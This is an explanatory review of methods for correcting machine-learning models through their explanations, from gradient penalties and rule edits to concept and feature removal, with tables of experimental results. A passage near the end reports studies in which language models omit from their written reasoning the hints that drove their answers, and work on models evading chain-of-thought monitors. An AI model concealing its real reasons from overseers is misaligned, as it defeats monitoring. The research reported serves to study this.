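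Perturbation has its own weakness when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues consider a weighted sum of $D$ irrelevant features that each predict the answer exactly and one relevant feature that predicts it with some noise. Training with random changes gives the relevant feature a weight of $K/(K + D)$, where $K$ is larger when that feature is less noisy. With $K = 10$, its weight is 0.91 if there is one irrelevant feature but only 0.1 if there are 90. The random changes largely cancel out when the 90 features are averaged, so their average remains a reliable shortcut.

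They therefore combine perturbation with the gradient penalty. On the digits with large patches, accuracy on the worst-classified digit was 46% with the gradient penalty, 51% with the search for damaging changes, and 96% with both. Results were more mixed on real skin photographs, where coloured patches appear only beside harmless lesions. The combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 70%, but accuracy on cancers fell from 80% to 70%, a loss that could outweigh the gain in a screening tool.

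### Newer losses

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, apply the same idea to the explanation instead of the prediction. Their loss, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalises the largest gradient anywhere in a region around each training example:

$$\ell(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\lVert\xi\rVert < \epsilon} \bigl\lVert m \odot \nabla_x f(x + m \odot \xi) \bigr\rVert_2.$$

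If the slope is small throughout the region, changing the irrelevant part within that region can't change the output much. The cubic model above would be penalised because its slope rises to 1.5 halfway between snow and grass.

This maximum is also too hard to compute exactly, so Ghitu and colleagues again approximate it with random samples, a gradient search or a calculated bound. But their formulas for these approximations measure how much the gradient changes within the region, not how large it is. The gradient of a weighted sum is the same everywhere, so the formulas would give a penalty of zero to the model that puts half its weight on snow. The researchers' good results suggest that their software also penalises the gradient's size.

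On the digits with small grey squares, accuracy on the worst-classified digit was 85% with RRR, 88% with Heo and colleagues' combined method and 95% with the bounded version of R4. Ghitu and colleagues also report that R4 works well when only a fifth of the training examples have masks. They give no results for the bounded version on text or on their largest image collection, so this strongest variant may be hard to use on large models.

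*Where Not to Learn* (2026) changes the attribution itself, using attributions that score sets of regions. Of its two explanation terms, one improved both accuracy and the match between heat maps and objects, while the other mainly improved the match. The paper cautions that a better match doesn't by itself show that the model relies less on the background.

*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) compared losses that constrain gradients with one that trains the model on copies of the images showing only the object. The gradient losses mainly made the heat maps look better, while training on the copies did more to change what the model relied on. This advantage depended on being able to cut the confounder out of the image. When the confounder was a tint over the whole image, the copies kept the tint, and the gradient losses became more competitive.

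## Correcting through training examples, rules, concepts and a language model's reasoning

Marking part of an input as irrelevant works when the error comes from one region, such as a patch of snow. But a heat map doesn't show why a region mattered. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) raises this objection for models that process text, where a decision may depend on how several words relate. It explains a prediction by the training examples that influenced it most. Other researchers explain predictions with rules, concepts, features inside the network or written reasoning, and the type of explanation affects what a person can correct.

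### Relabelling old examples

A model that has learned from wrong labels may disagree with a new label that is right. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) introduces a method called CINCER to address this. It handles examples that arrive one at a time with unreliable labels, such as people's reports of their own activities to a personal assistant. In an earlier approach, skeptical learning, the person is asked to check a new label if the model strongly disagrees with it, but never to recheck labels already accepted. CINCER shows the new example next to the old one that most supports the model's disagreement. The person can relabel either or both, and the model then retrains.

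CINCER measures the disagreement as a margin,

$$\mu = P(\hat{y} \mid x) - P(\tilde{y} \mid x),$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the category the model predicts and $\tilde{y}$ is the label that came with the example. Suppose a photograph arrives with the label "husky", and the model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 and "husky" 0.1. The margin is 0.8. The experiments used a threshold of 0.2, so CINCER would ask about this photograph.

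It then looks for the training example whose removal would most raise the probability of "husky". The paper calls this a counter-example, but it is an existing training example and not an altered copy like caipi's. Retraining the model without each example in turn would take far too long, so CINCER estimates the effect with influence functions. It picks the example $z_k$ that maximises

$$-\nabla_\theta \ell(\tilde{z}, \theta)^\top F(\theta)^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z_k, \theta).$$

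Here $\ell$ is the prediction loss, $\tilde{z}$ is the new photograph with its label, and $F$ (the Fisher information matrix) describes how sensitive the model's probabilities are to changes in its parameters. The expression estimates how much the loss on the new label would grow if $z_k$ counted for more in training. A high value means fitting the old example makes the new label harder to fit, which explains the disagreement. The old example's label is also worth checking, because correcting it would change the model a good deal.

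Influence functions normally use a matrix of second derivatives instead of $F$. That matrix is reliable only near a minimum of the loss, where networks rarely finish training. Using $F$ gave more stable results, even when CINCER computed it only for the last layer.

CINCER considers only old examples whose label matches the model's prediction, so the person in this case would see an old photograph labelled "wolf". If the photograph shows a wolf, the new label is probably wrong. If it shows a husky, the old label is wrong and probably caused the model's prediction.

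Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five datasets after corrupting 20% of the training labels at random. They compared it with skeptical learning and with a version of CINCER that deletes the misleading old example instead of relabelling it. CINCER cleaned 33% to 80% more examples than these alternatives and produced better classifiers. In only about 5% of its queries were both examples correctly labelled.

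CINCER is better suited to random labelling errors than to systematic ones. If an annotator had labelled every grey husky "wolf", CINCER would have to uncover the mistakes one pair at a time. It also can't remove a confounder such as snow by relabelling, because the photos of wolves in snow already have the correct label.

The user also cannot explain why two similar examples deserve different labels. *Talking Back* (2025) proposes a way to do this. When the system challenges a label by pointing to a similar example, the user could reply that some property is much larger in the new example. The system might then find a third example where that property is even larger, and the user would have to name another difference. Such a reply is more specific than a reason for a single label because it identifies what separates two similar examples.

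*InfFeed* (2024) uses influence functions to save annotators' time. When another method has already labelled new data, InfFeed selects the labels that annotators should recheck.

### Copying examples that share a fault

*HILDIF* (Zylberajch, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) uses influential examples to repair a different kind of fault. The task for BERT, a pretrained language model, was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. BERT had learned a shortcut, nearly always predicting "follows" if the first sentence contained all the words of the second. By that rule, "the lawyer called the doctor" follows from "the doctor called the lawyer".

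HILDIF takes an example from the validation data and finds the training examples that should most improve the model's prediction for it if given more weight. Teso and colleagues describe the person's task as checking whether each training example's influence is justified. In the experiment, though, the person rated from 1 to 5 how similar the training example was to the validation example, where "similar" meant sharing the same type of misleading pattern. For each point of the rating, HILDIF generated ten new versions of the training example by swapping in synonyms or translating the text into another language and back. It then trained BERT further on these versions.

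A rating of 5 therefore adds 50 examples, but a rating of 1 still adds ten. The person can't reject an example altogether.

The table shows accuracy on test pairs where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The results use five hand-picked validation examples, with 20 influential training examples for each. In the version without ratings, every training example counted as a 5.

| How the second sentence relates to the first | Original model | New examples, no ratings | New examples, with ratings |
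|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only its words | 1.0% | 3.8% | 20.8% |
| Is an unbroken stretch of it | 1.3% | 4.0% | 18.8% |
| Is a grammatical unit of it | 5.7% | 32.3% | 41.6% |

The ratings clearly helped, although guessing would have scored 50%. But they also lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 92.7% on pairs where the second sentence used only words from the first and did follow from it.

When Zylberajch and colleagues chose the validation examples at random, the ratings made little or no difference. Many of the pairs were then hard to compare because they contained several misleading patterns or none. So HILDIF worked best when someone already knew the fault and could choose examples of it. One expert supplied all the ratings, and finding the influential examples took about seven minutes per validation example.

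### Editing rules after the model has answered

Editing one rule can affect many cases at once, so rules are useful for policy changes. Daly and colleagues' method, Overlay, layers edited rules on top of a trained model. A separate program learns short rules that approximate the model's answers, and the user can edit both a rule's conditions and the answer it gives.

Suppose the rule is "approve if age is above 26 and income is above 50,000", and the lender changes 26 to 30. Overlay stores both versions of the rule, along with a transformation for applicants who get different results under them: if the age is above 26 but not above 30, change it to 25. When a 28-year-old applies, Overlay changes the age to 25 and runs the model again. The lender can treat the edit as a soft constraint, in which case the model's answer to the altered application stands, or as a hard constraint, in which case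 the answer comes directly from the edited rule.

Soft constraints preserve what the model has learned about features that aren't in the rule, but they work only if the altered feature can change the model's output. For example, suppose a model approves anyone whose income in thousands plus twice their age exceeds 104. It approves everyone who satisfies the original rule, so the rule looks like a reasonable explanation.

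| Applicant | Score | Score with age set to 25 | Soft constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 28, income 52,000 | 108 | 102 | Reject | Reject |
| Age 28, income 90,000 | 146 | 140 | Approve | Reject |

The soft constraint fails for the second applicant because her high income outweighs the change in age. The lender's policy is to reject her, but the model has no age limit at that income. If the lender instead added a condition on occupation and the model didn't use occupation, changing the applicant's occupation would never change the model's decision. Overlay deteriorates as edits move further from what the model learned because it can move an application across the model's existing boundaries but can't create new ones.

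Hard constraints always follow the edit but ignore everything else about the applicant. In Daly and colleagues' tests on four datasets, soft constraints were usually more accurate, but hard constraints did better on noughts and crosses, where rules completely determine the outcome. When the researchers trained the underlying model on only 2% of the data, soft constraints soon fell behind ordinary active learning, while hard constraints overtook it. Daly and colleagues suggest that a widening gap between soft and hard constraints could be a signal to retrain the model.

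A program simulated the user in these tests, and its rules came from the entire dataset, including the test data. The results therefore show what very good rules can achieve, and a real expert's rules may not be as good.

### Turning rules into training data

*FROTE* (Feedback Rule-Based Oversampling Technique; Alkan, Wei and colleagues, 2022) changes the model itself by generating training examples that follow the edited rules and retraining the model on them. If the user allows it, FROTE can also relabel or remove existing examples that contradict the rules.

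To make a new example, FROTE takes an existing example $x_i$ that the rule covers and a similar one, $x_j$, and picks a random point between them:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \omega\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad 0 < \omega < 1.$$

If the rule rejects applicants between 26 and 30, FROTE might combine the records of a 27-year-old earning 60,000 and a 29-year-old earning 80,000. With $\omega = 0.5$, this gives a 28-year-old earning 70,000, and FROTE labels this new example "reject", as the rule requires. It adds a batch of such examples, retrains the model, and measures how often the model agrees with the rules on cases they cover and how accurate it is elsewhere. FROTE keeps the batch only if the combined result improves. When too few examples in the data satisfy a rule, FROTE temporarily drops some of the rule's conditions to find examples to start from, then makes sure the new examples satisfy the full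 rule.

FROTE retrains the model, which can create a boundary that the old model lacked, so it can handle edits that Overlay's soft constraints can't. Alkan and colleagues compared the methods on breast cancer and mushroom data, using a score from 0 to 1 that combines agreement with the rules and performance on cases the rules don't cover. FROTE raised the score by 0.009 to 0.041. Soft constraints changed it by between −0.017 and 0.006, and hard constraints lowered it by 0.15 to 0.24.

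The figures for hard constraints probably exaggerate their weakness. Alkan and colleagues simulated edits by randomly altering learned rules, for instance by reversing a comparison. In Overlay, an edited rule replaces the original, so a case that satisfied only the original gets the opposite answer. In FROTE, a rule applies only to the cases it covers, and the score compared the answers for all other cases with their original labels. Overlay would then lose points for reversing answers, even if the user meant the edit to replace the original rule and so wanted them reversed.

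An Overlay edit takes effect immediately, whereas FROTE has to retrain the model, with up to 200 rounds allowed in its experiments. Beyond a certain number of artificial examples, the harm to overall accuracy also outweighs the better agreement with the rules. Alkan and colleagues therefore see the two methods as complementary. A lender could apply a policy change through Overlay at once and build it into the model with FROTE later, so that patches don't accumulate and become hard to maintain.

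Neither method can use contradictory rules until someone resolves the conflict. Suppose one expert rejects everyone under 30 and another approves everyone who earns over 100,000. They disagree about a 28-year-old earning 120,000. Daly and colleagues simply assume that such conflicts don't occur, and note that a real system would have to show users which other rules an edit affects. Alkan and colleagues offer three options:

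- Remove the overlap from both rules, so that neither applies to this applicant.
- Write a new rule for the overlap that mixes the two answers, for example by approving with a probability of 50%.
- Ask the experts to agree.

Only the last option settles what the policy is. With the mixed rule, about half of the artificial examples in the overlap would be labelled "approve" and half "reject", which would mostly train the model to give the two labels similar probabilities there.

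### What a highlighted car leaves out

Rules refer to features that already have names, such as age and income, but the pixels of a photograph aren't named. Teso and colleagues illustrate the problem with a heat map that highlights a red sports car. The model may have responded to the presence of a car, its type or its colour, and the heat map looks the same in each case because all three occupy the same pixels. A person who wants the model to ignore the colour can't express this by marking a region, because a mask over the car would also hide its type.

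Concept-based models, such as the bird classifier by Koh and colleagues, make this possible because they decide only from concepts they have recognised, such as "red" and "sports car". Often they combine these in a weighted sum,

$$s(x) = \sum_j w_j\, c_j(x),$$

where $c_j(x)$ measures how strongly concept $j$ is present and $w_j$ is its weight. The explanation lists how much each concept contributed. If an insurer's model gives most of the weight to "red", a person can now object to the colour and leave the type of car alone.

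Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, tested this kind of correction on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-generated pictures of simple objects with built-in confounders. Pictures in one category contain a large cube and a large cylinder, but in the training pictures the large cube is always grey. A heat map that highlights the cube looks reasonable because the cube is part of the correct rule. But their model represents each object by its properties, so its explanation can show that the model relies on the colour.

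The user replies with a logical statement, such as that grey should not count for this category. An explanation penalty, like the one Ross and colleagues apply to pixels, then acts on the part of the model that reasons about the objects. Stammer and colleagues found that these explanations revealed confounders that heat maps could not, and that the feedback made the model rely less on them.

### Faulty concepts and faulty weights

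Adjusting how a model combines its concepts works only if the concepts are sound. Suppose a lender's model has a concept called "professional" that actually responds to the applicant's postcode. A loan officer who reads that an applicant was approved as a professional sees nothing wrong. If the officer does become suspicious and lowers the concept's weight, $w_j$, the concept itself, $c_j$, still responds to postcode, and genuine professionals lose out too.

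Conversely, if the concept is accurate but the model gives it too much weight, retraining the part that recognises professionals would damage something that works. Teso and colleagues cite a framework by Bontempelli and colleagues that establishes whether the concept or its weight is at fault before asking for a correction.

*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli et al., 2022) introduces ProtoPDebug, a method for correcting the concepts an image network uses. It is designed for networks that learn a set of typical parts and classify a new picture by how closely its regions resemble them. A person looks at a learned part and accepts or rejects it with a single click. An additional term in the training objective then steers the network away from rejected parts.

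If a network has learned a patch of snow as a typical part of a wolf, a person can reject that part once, and the correction applies to every picture that contains such a patch. With masks, someone would have to mark the snow in each picture separately. But a learned part can be ambiguous, like the red sports car. If the part is a grey, pointed ear, the person can't tell from the picture whether the network matches its shape or its colour.

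Sometimes the model lacks the concept it needs. *Learning Visually Grounded Domain Ontologies via Embodied Conversation and Explanation* (2024) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar visual concepts in conversation with a teacher. The agent explains its judgements and also learns from the teacher's corrections to those explanations.

### Correcting a causal model

A concept can have a sensible name and a large weight without causing the outcome. Causal models address this by specifying which variables affect which others, usually in a graph with an arrow for each direct effect. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (Dhami and Kersting, 2025) describes a causal version of XIL, which it credits to work from 2023, where an expert interactively corrects the causal model until it matches the expert's understanding.

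The running example is Hans, a 93-year-old man with poor mobility. In the graph, age affects nutrition and health, nutrition affects health, and health affects mobility. When asked why Hans's mobility is poor, the system uses "because" for his health, which it traces mainly to his age, and "although" for his nutrition.

The choice between "because" and "although" depends on the signs of the effects and on whether each value is above or below average. Better health improves mobility, and Hans is below average on both, so his health is a "because". Better nutrition improves health, but his nutrition is above average while his health is below average, so his nutrition is an "although". A doctor who believes that age also affects mobility directly, for example through weaker muscles, could add an arrow from age to mobility.

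Adding the arrow changes the causal model and its explanations, but it changes decisions only if another system uses that model to make them. The original explanation method also handles only a few variables at a single moment. Dhami and Kersting extend it to changes over time, so that Hans's mobility today can depend on his health last year.

Other recent work does not yet include correction. *CausalXRL* (2026) learns causal graphs that explain the behaviour of software agents, but leaves expert editing of those graphs to future work. It also reports that graphs with hundreds of variables remain difficult to learn and display. *Position* (2026) argues that a fully accurate causal model is often unattainable in practice, and recommends approximate models that users refine through feedback.

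### Switching off features inside a network

Neural networks also form features that nobody named or designed. FIND, which Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues introduced in 2020, lets people inspect such features in a text classifier and disable the bad ones. For each feature in the classifier's final layers, FIND traces its response back to words across all the training texts and shows the most important words as a word cloud. If a feature responds mainly to "love" and the classifier uses it to detect spam, the person can disable it.

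The classifier normally computes its scores as $Wf + b$, where $f$ lists the strength of each feature and $W$ holds the weights. FIND changes this to

$$(W \odot Q)f + b,$$

where $Q$ contains a 0 for every connection that the person has cut and a 1 for the rest. An explanation penalty only discourages reliance on a confounder, whereas a zero in $Q$ rules out that connection. The classifier may still pick up the same information through another feature, however.

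Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that FIND worked better on major faults, such as gender bias in detecting abusive language, than on subtler ones, such as those in a classifier of product reviews applied to a new type of product. They suspect that an overview of a complex model can't show enough detail for people to notice small faults.

A single feature may also respond to several unrelated things, and disabling it then removes useful information too. Marks, Rager and colleagues addressed this problem in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) by using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. These features tend to be easier to interpret than the model's original units.

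The SHIFT method finds the features that most affect a classifier's output and shows a person the texts that activate each one. The person decides which features are irrelevant to the task, and SHIFT sets them to zero. In the main test, a classifier had to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, but all the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women. After a person removed the features related to gender, accuracy on balanced data rose from about 62% to about 88%. Retraining the classifier without those features raised accuracy to about 93%.

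This correction required no biographies of female professors or male nurses, which is useful when such data don't exist. But the method depends on the autoencoder, which reproduces the model's activity imperfectly, so a confounder can survive in the part it misses. The person also judges each feature from a sample of texts, which may mislead them about what the feature does in other texts.

### Editing a language model's reasoning

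Language models can write out intermediate steps before they give an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. These steps seem like an ideal explanation to correct because they are in ordinary language and a person can rewrite them. The model generates each word from the text so far, so changing a step can affect everything after it.

*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) presents a prototype of this kind called Hippo. It arranges the model's reasoning as a tree of topics that users can inspect and change while the model works towards an answer. In a study with 16 participants, people used it to interrupt mistaken reasoning and steer the model towards answers that suited them. The edits changed the current answer but not how the model would reason in a later conversation, so Hippo is at best a borderline case of XIML.

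Editing a model's written reasoning doesn't always change its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then let the model finish. The answer often changed on some tasks but hardly ever on others. Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. A user of such a model could fix a faulty step and still get the same wrong answer.

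A model's written reasoning can also omit what decided its answer. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models solved multiple-choice questions in which the correct answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and justified the choice in their reasoning without mentioning the pattern.

Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length. They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Newer models have replaced both, so the exact figures may no longer apply. Like the snow behind the wolf, the hint affects the answer, and a reader who sees no mention of it has no reason to correct anything.

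A language model's written reasoning is more informative when the model can't solve the task without it, as Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. If a problem takes several steps that the model has to write down, the text is part of the computation, so it is harder for the model to leave out what matters. For easy questions, the model may settle on the answer regardless of what it writes.

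Written reasoning is therefore a partial explanation at best. A written step may have contributed to the answer, but a factor's absence from the text is weak evidence that it played no part. Editing a step and checking whether the answer changes is a useful test, but a change does not prove that the original step mattered, because the model may have followed the edited text as a new instruction.

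## Does correcting the explanation fix the model?

The case for using XIML to repair models rests on an argument with four premises:

1. A model can be right for the wrong reasons, and its accuracy on labelled data may not reveal this.
2. An explanation reveals it.
3. A person who sees the explanation recognises the fault and corrects it.
4. Training on the correction stops the model from relying on the confounder.

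If all four premises hold, people can repair faults that they would miss with labels alone. The third premise is about people. Experiments on the fourth usually replace the person with a program that marks the confounder perfectly, so they show what ideal feedback can achieve.

### Diseased leaves on a nutrient gel

Schramowski and colleagues applied all four steps to a real scientific problem. They wanted a network to tell healthy sugar beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They cut small discs from the leaves, laid them on agar (a nutrient gel) and imaged them on five consecutive days. One dataset contained ordinary colour images and the other hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths of light. Only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

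The network for the hyperspectral images reached a balanced accuracy of 99%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on each category, so a model that always answers "infected" scores 50%, even though about three quarters of the samples were infected. The 99% score seemed too high for such a hard task, so the researchers grouped the network's Grad-CAM heat maps to see what it was using. The maps highlighted leaf tissue for healthy samples but the gel for infected ones, even when the leaf had visible spots. Measurements confirmed that the gel under infected leaves reflected light differently from the gel under healthy ones.

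A plant biologist judged that the background was always a wrong reason for a prediction. The researchers turned this judgement into masks and retrained the network with a Grad-CAM penalty. The heat maps then stayed on the tissue and often picked out the leaf spots, but accuracy fell to 95%.

That fall is weak evidence about whether the correction worked, because the test images contained the same gel, and a network that stops relying on the gel should do worse on images where the gel helps it predict the answer. The researchers had no images without the gel, so they replaced the background of the test images with average values, calculated in two ways.

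| Background of the test images | Uncorrected network | Corrected network |
|---|---|---|
| Original gel | 99% | 95% |
| Average of the areas outside the leaf | 81% | 87% |
| Average of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

With the second replacement, the uncorrected network did no better than guessing, while the corrected one still got most samples right. This is good evidence for the fourth premise. But the corrected network also lost 8 to 13 points when the background changed. It may still have used the gel a little, or it may have done worse because the new images were unlike any it had trained on.

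The correction worked less well on the colour images, where the network never fully ignored the background. Schramowski and colleagues point out that the corrected hyperspectral network relied mainly on wavelengths that a colour image doesn't record. A penalty can only move a model to better evidence if the input contains it, so the colour network had less to use in place of the background.

The leaf experiment supports the first premise, since the model was highly accurate for the wrong reasons. But a developer with labelled images that lacked the confounder could have detected the fault just by measuring accuracy on them, so explanations matter most when nobody has such images or knows to collect them.

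### Faults that nobody suspects

This is also the hardest case for the second premise. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) describe an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag in the images. They investigated whether explanations would alert her.

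They built faulty models by contaminating the training data. In one task, a network estimated a patient's age group from an X-ray of the hand, and the researchers added a hospital tag to the images from one age group. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background, and other tasks used knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. To check that a model $f$ really relied on the planted signal $s$, which went with category $j$, they measured

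$$\Pr\bigl[f(x + s) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\bigr].$$

This is how often adding the signal moves an image into category $j$ when the model had placed it elsewhere. They counted a model as faulty if this rate was above 0.85, and as sound if it was below 0.1 for every signal and category.

They then compared heat maps using a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak and 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate. For hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty model's maps resembled a map of the tag alone, with scores from 0.65 to 0.81 across four attribution methods. An engineer who already suspects the tag can therefore use the maps to confirm it. But the sound model's maps also resembled the map of the tag, with scores from 0.46 to 0.61, even though that model ignored the tag. A user who trusted such a map would correct a fault that isn't there. None of the methods reliably showed when a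 model relied on the blur.

The engineer may also see only X-rays without the tag. The heat maps then can't highlight it, so she has to notice something odd in the maps of ordinary images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations give her no clear warning. For three of the four methods, the faulty model's maps did differ from the sound model's, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak by the researchers' rule of thumb. But an engineer with only one model can't make that comparison.

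They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned some participants that the classifier might rely on a spurious signal. The table shows the median ratings of the faulty classifier.

| Explanation | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
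| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 |

The concept scores measured how strongly the classifier responded to concepts chosen in advance. Only participants who had both these scores and a warning tended to reject the faulty classifier. Explanations did lower unwarned participants' ratings from 4 to 3, which suggests that they raised some doubt, but people can doubt a classifier without knowing what to correct.

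Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They constructed ideal heat maps, which highlighted exactly what a faulty or a sound model used, and compared them with random noise. On images without the planted signal, the measure meant to show whether an explanation gives a warning was nearly the same for the ideal maps (0.991) as for the noise (0.996).

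They propose a different test, in which a second classifier predicts from an explanation whether the model behind it is faulty or sound. They trained 100 networks of each kind and held back 30 of each for the test. On pictures of simple shapes with a planted square, the second classifier was right 80% of the time using heat maps and 89% using influential training examples, compared with 50% for random guessing. When the planted signal was noise over the whole picture, it was right 72% and 80% of the time, respectively.

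The explanations therefore contained information about the faults, even though the second classifier was given no description of them. Cardozo and colleagues add that people often can't see this information. The second classifier was also trained on 140 networks labelled as faulty or sound, whereas a user normally has one network of unknown quality. The second premise requires an explanation to reveal the fault to a person, and this experiment doesn't show that it does.

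Interactive use is more favourable in that the user usually sees examples from the same source as the training data, so a common confounder will appear in many of them, as the snow did in the wolf experiment. Repeated correction can also expose faults that the first explanations did not show. Friedrich and colleagues noticed the dark corners of their skin photographs after penalising the model for using coloured patches. This does answer the objection, but it is a single case, and they were researchers studying shortcuts.

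### Planted confounders and perfect corrections

The cleanest evidence for the fourth premise comes from confounders that researchers planted. Teso and Kersting used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small pictures of clothing in ten categories. They added a square to the corner of the pictures, as Ross and colleagues had done with the digits. The square's shade predicted the category only in the training data.

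Without corrections, their network reached 98% accuracy on the training data and 48% on the test data. Adding one counterexample for every training picture raised test accuracy to 82%, three raised it to 85% and five to 86%. Input gradient penalties also gave 85%. Training accuracy fell to between 90% and 94%, as expected when a network stops using a shortcut that works only on the training data.

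This experiment leaves out the interaction. A program randomised the squares in every training picture using their known positions, so nobody had to find them in an explanation. A developer who knew about the squares could have altered the pictures in the same way without XIML. The result strongly supports the fourth premise but isn't evidence for or against the second.

Friedrich and colleagues compared six methods on three datasets. DecoyMNIST and DecoyFMNIST add such squares to the pictures of digits and clothing. ISIC19 contains about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, and some photographs of harmless lesions have coloured patches beside the lesion. The researchers removed photographs with patches from the main test set so that a network couldn't use the patches to raise its score. The table gives test accuracy, averaged over five runs.

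| | DecoyMNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without squares | 98.8% | 89.1% | – |
| Uncorrected | 78.9% | 58.3% | 88.4% |
| RRR | 98.8% | 89.4% | 88.1% |
| RRR-G | 97.4% | 78.6% | 88.4% |
| RBR | 99.1% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% | 87.9% |
| HINT | 96.6% | 58.2% | 87.7% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 87.7% | 87.5% |

On the digit pictures with squares, every method recovered roughly all of the lost accuracy. On the clothing pictures with squares, RRR-G and CDEP remained more than ten points below the network trained without squares, although Friedrich and colleagues say that only HINT failed to recover the lost accuracy there.

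No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs. Results on a second test set, which contained the same cancers but had patches beside the harmless lesions, suggest why. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% on this set, 4.6 points more than on the set without patches, which suggests that it used the patches. Successful corrections should have shrunk this gap, but RRR-G reduced it only to 3.9 points, and with RRR it grew to 6.1. The harmless lesions in the two sets may differ in other ways too, but Friedrich and colleagues also conclude that the patches still had some influence.

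The results for the squares are probably better than a user could expect in practice. The researchers tried penalty weights from 0.01 to 1,000,000 for each method and kept the one with the highest test accuracy. Choosing a weight this way requires test images in which the confounder no longer predicts the answer, and a user who had those would already know about the fault. RRR was the least sensitive to the choice of weight, and counterexamples don't need a weight.

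Most of these comparisons also used a correction for every training image, although RRR needed only a few dozen masks.

People often find a fault only after training has finished. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks normally for 50 passes through the data, until they relied heavily on the squares, and then switched on each method. They report that all the methods except CDEP and RBR repaired the trained networks. RRR first caused a sharp drop in accuracy, so a user who stopped early might have concluded that the correction had harmed the network.

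### Whether the mask makes the difference

A rise in accuracy doesn't prove that a correction worked, because the extra training term could have helped for some other reason. To check this, Friedrich and colleagues used masks that marked a small rectangle at the top or bottom edge of the image, touching neither the digit nor the square. They also used masks that covered only half of the correct region. The table shows each method's accuracy gain on the digits over the uncorrected network, in percentage points.

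| Region marked | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct region | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
| Half of it | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| Unrelated rectangle | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |

With CDEP, accuracy rose almost as much from the unrelated rectangle as from the correct mask, even though the rectangle contains no information about the square. So when a user marks the square and accuracy rises, the rise can't show that the user found the right fault or that the network learned that the square is irrelevant. A user who marked the wrong region would see nearly the same improvement and believe that the diagnosis was right.

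The cause is unclear. CDEP gained only 3.5 points with blank masks, so it needs some marked region, but the location of that region hardly mattered. This may be because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a penalty at one point on the edge changes its response to squares at another. On clothing images, CDEP still achieved about two thirds of its full gain with the unrelated rectangle. Friedrich and colleagues treat this as a failed sanity check.

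RRR and counterexamples gained about 20 points from correct masks but little from unrelated ones, so their improvement depends on what the mask marks. RBR often collapsed when the masks were unrelated, so it would be risky to use with people who make mistakes.

In Friedrich and colleagues' tests, some methods produced much smaller gains with half masks than with complete ones. On the digits, half masks cut the gain from RRR-G by about half and the gain from counterexamples by two thirds. On clothing, the gain from counterexamples fell from 29.4 points to 3.4, and the gain from RBR fell from 29.3 to 16. These figures don't support the paper's description of half masks as nearly on par with complete ones for all methods.

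On clothing, HINT gained 21 points with half masks but nothing with complete ones. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that rewards are too weak to overcome a confounder. HINT was also among the methods whose training sometimes broke down, so unstable training may explain the failure better than weak rewards do.

### Judging a repair by its heat maps

A user without suitable test images may judge a repair by asking for new explanations. Friedrich and colleagues automate this with a wrong-reason score,

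$$\text{WR}(X, M) = \frac{\sum_i b_i M_i}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

Here $M_i$ is 1 if pixel $i$ belongs to the confounder, and $b_i$ is 1 if the heat map's positive value at that pixel exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all test maps. The score is the share of the confounder that the heat map highlights. The table gives some scores for the digits under three explanation methods.

| | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | LIME |
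|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 23.1% | 38.7% | 59.8% |
| RRR | 0.0% | 13.3% | 32.1% |
| RRR-G | 11.9% | 1.5% | 33.3% |
| HINT | 11.9% | 46.8% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 7.3% | 14.7% | 36.9% |

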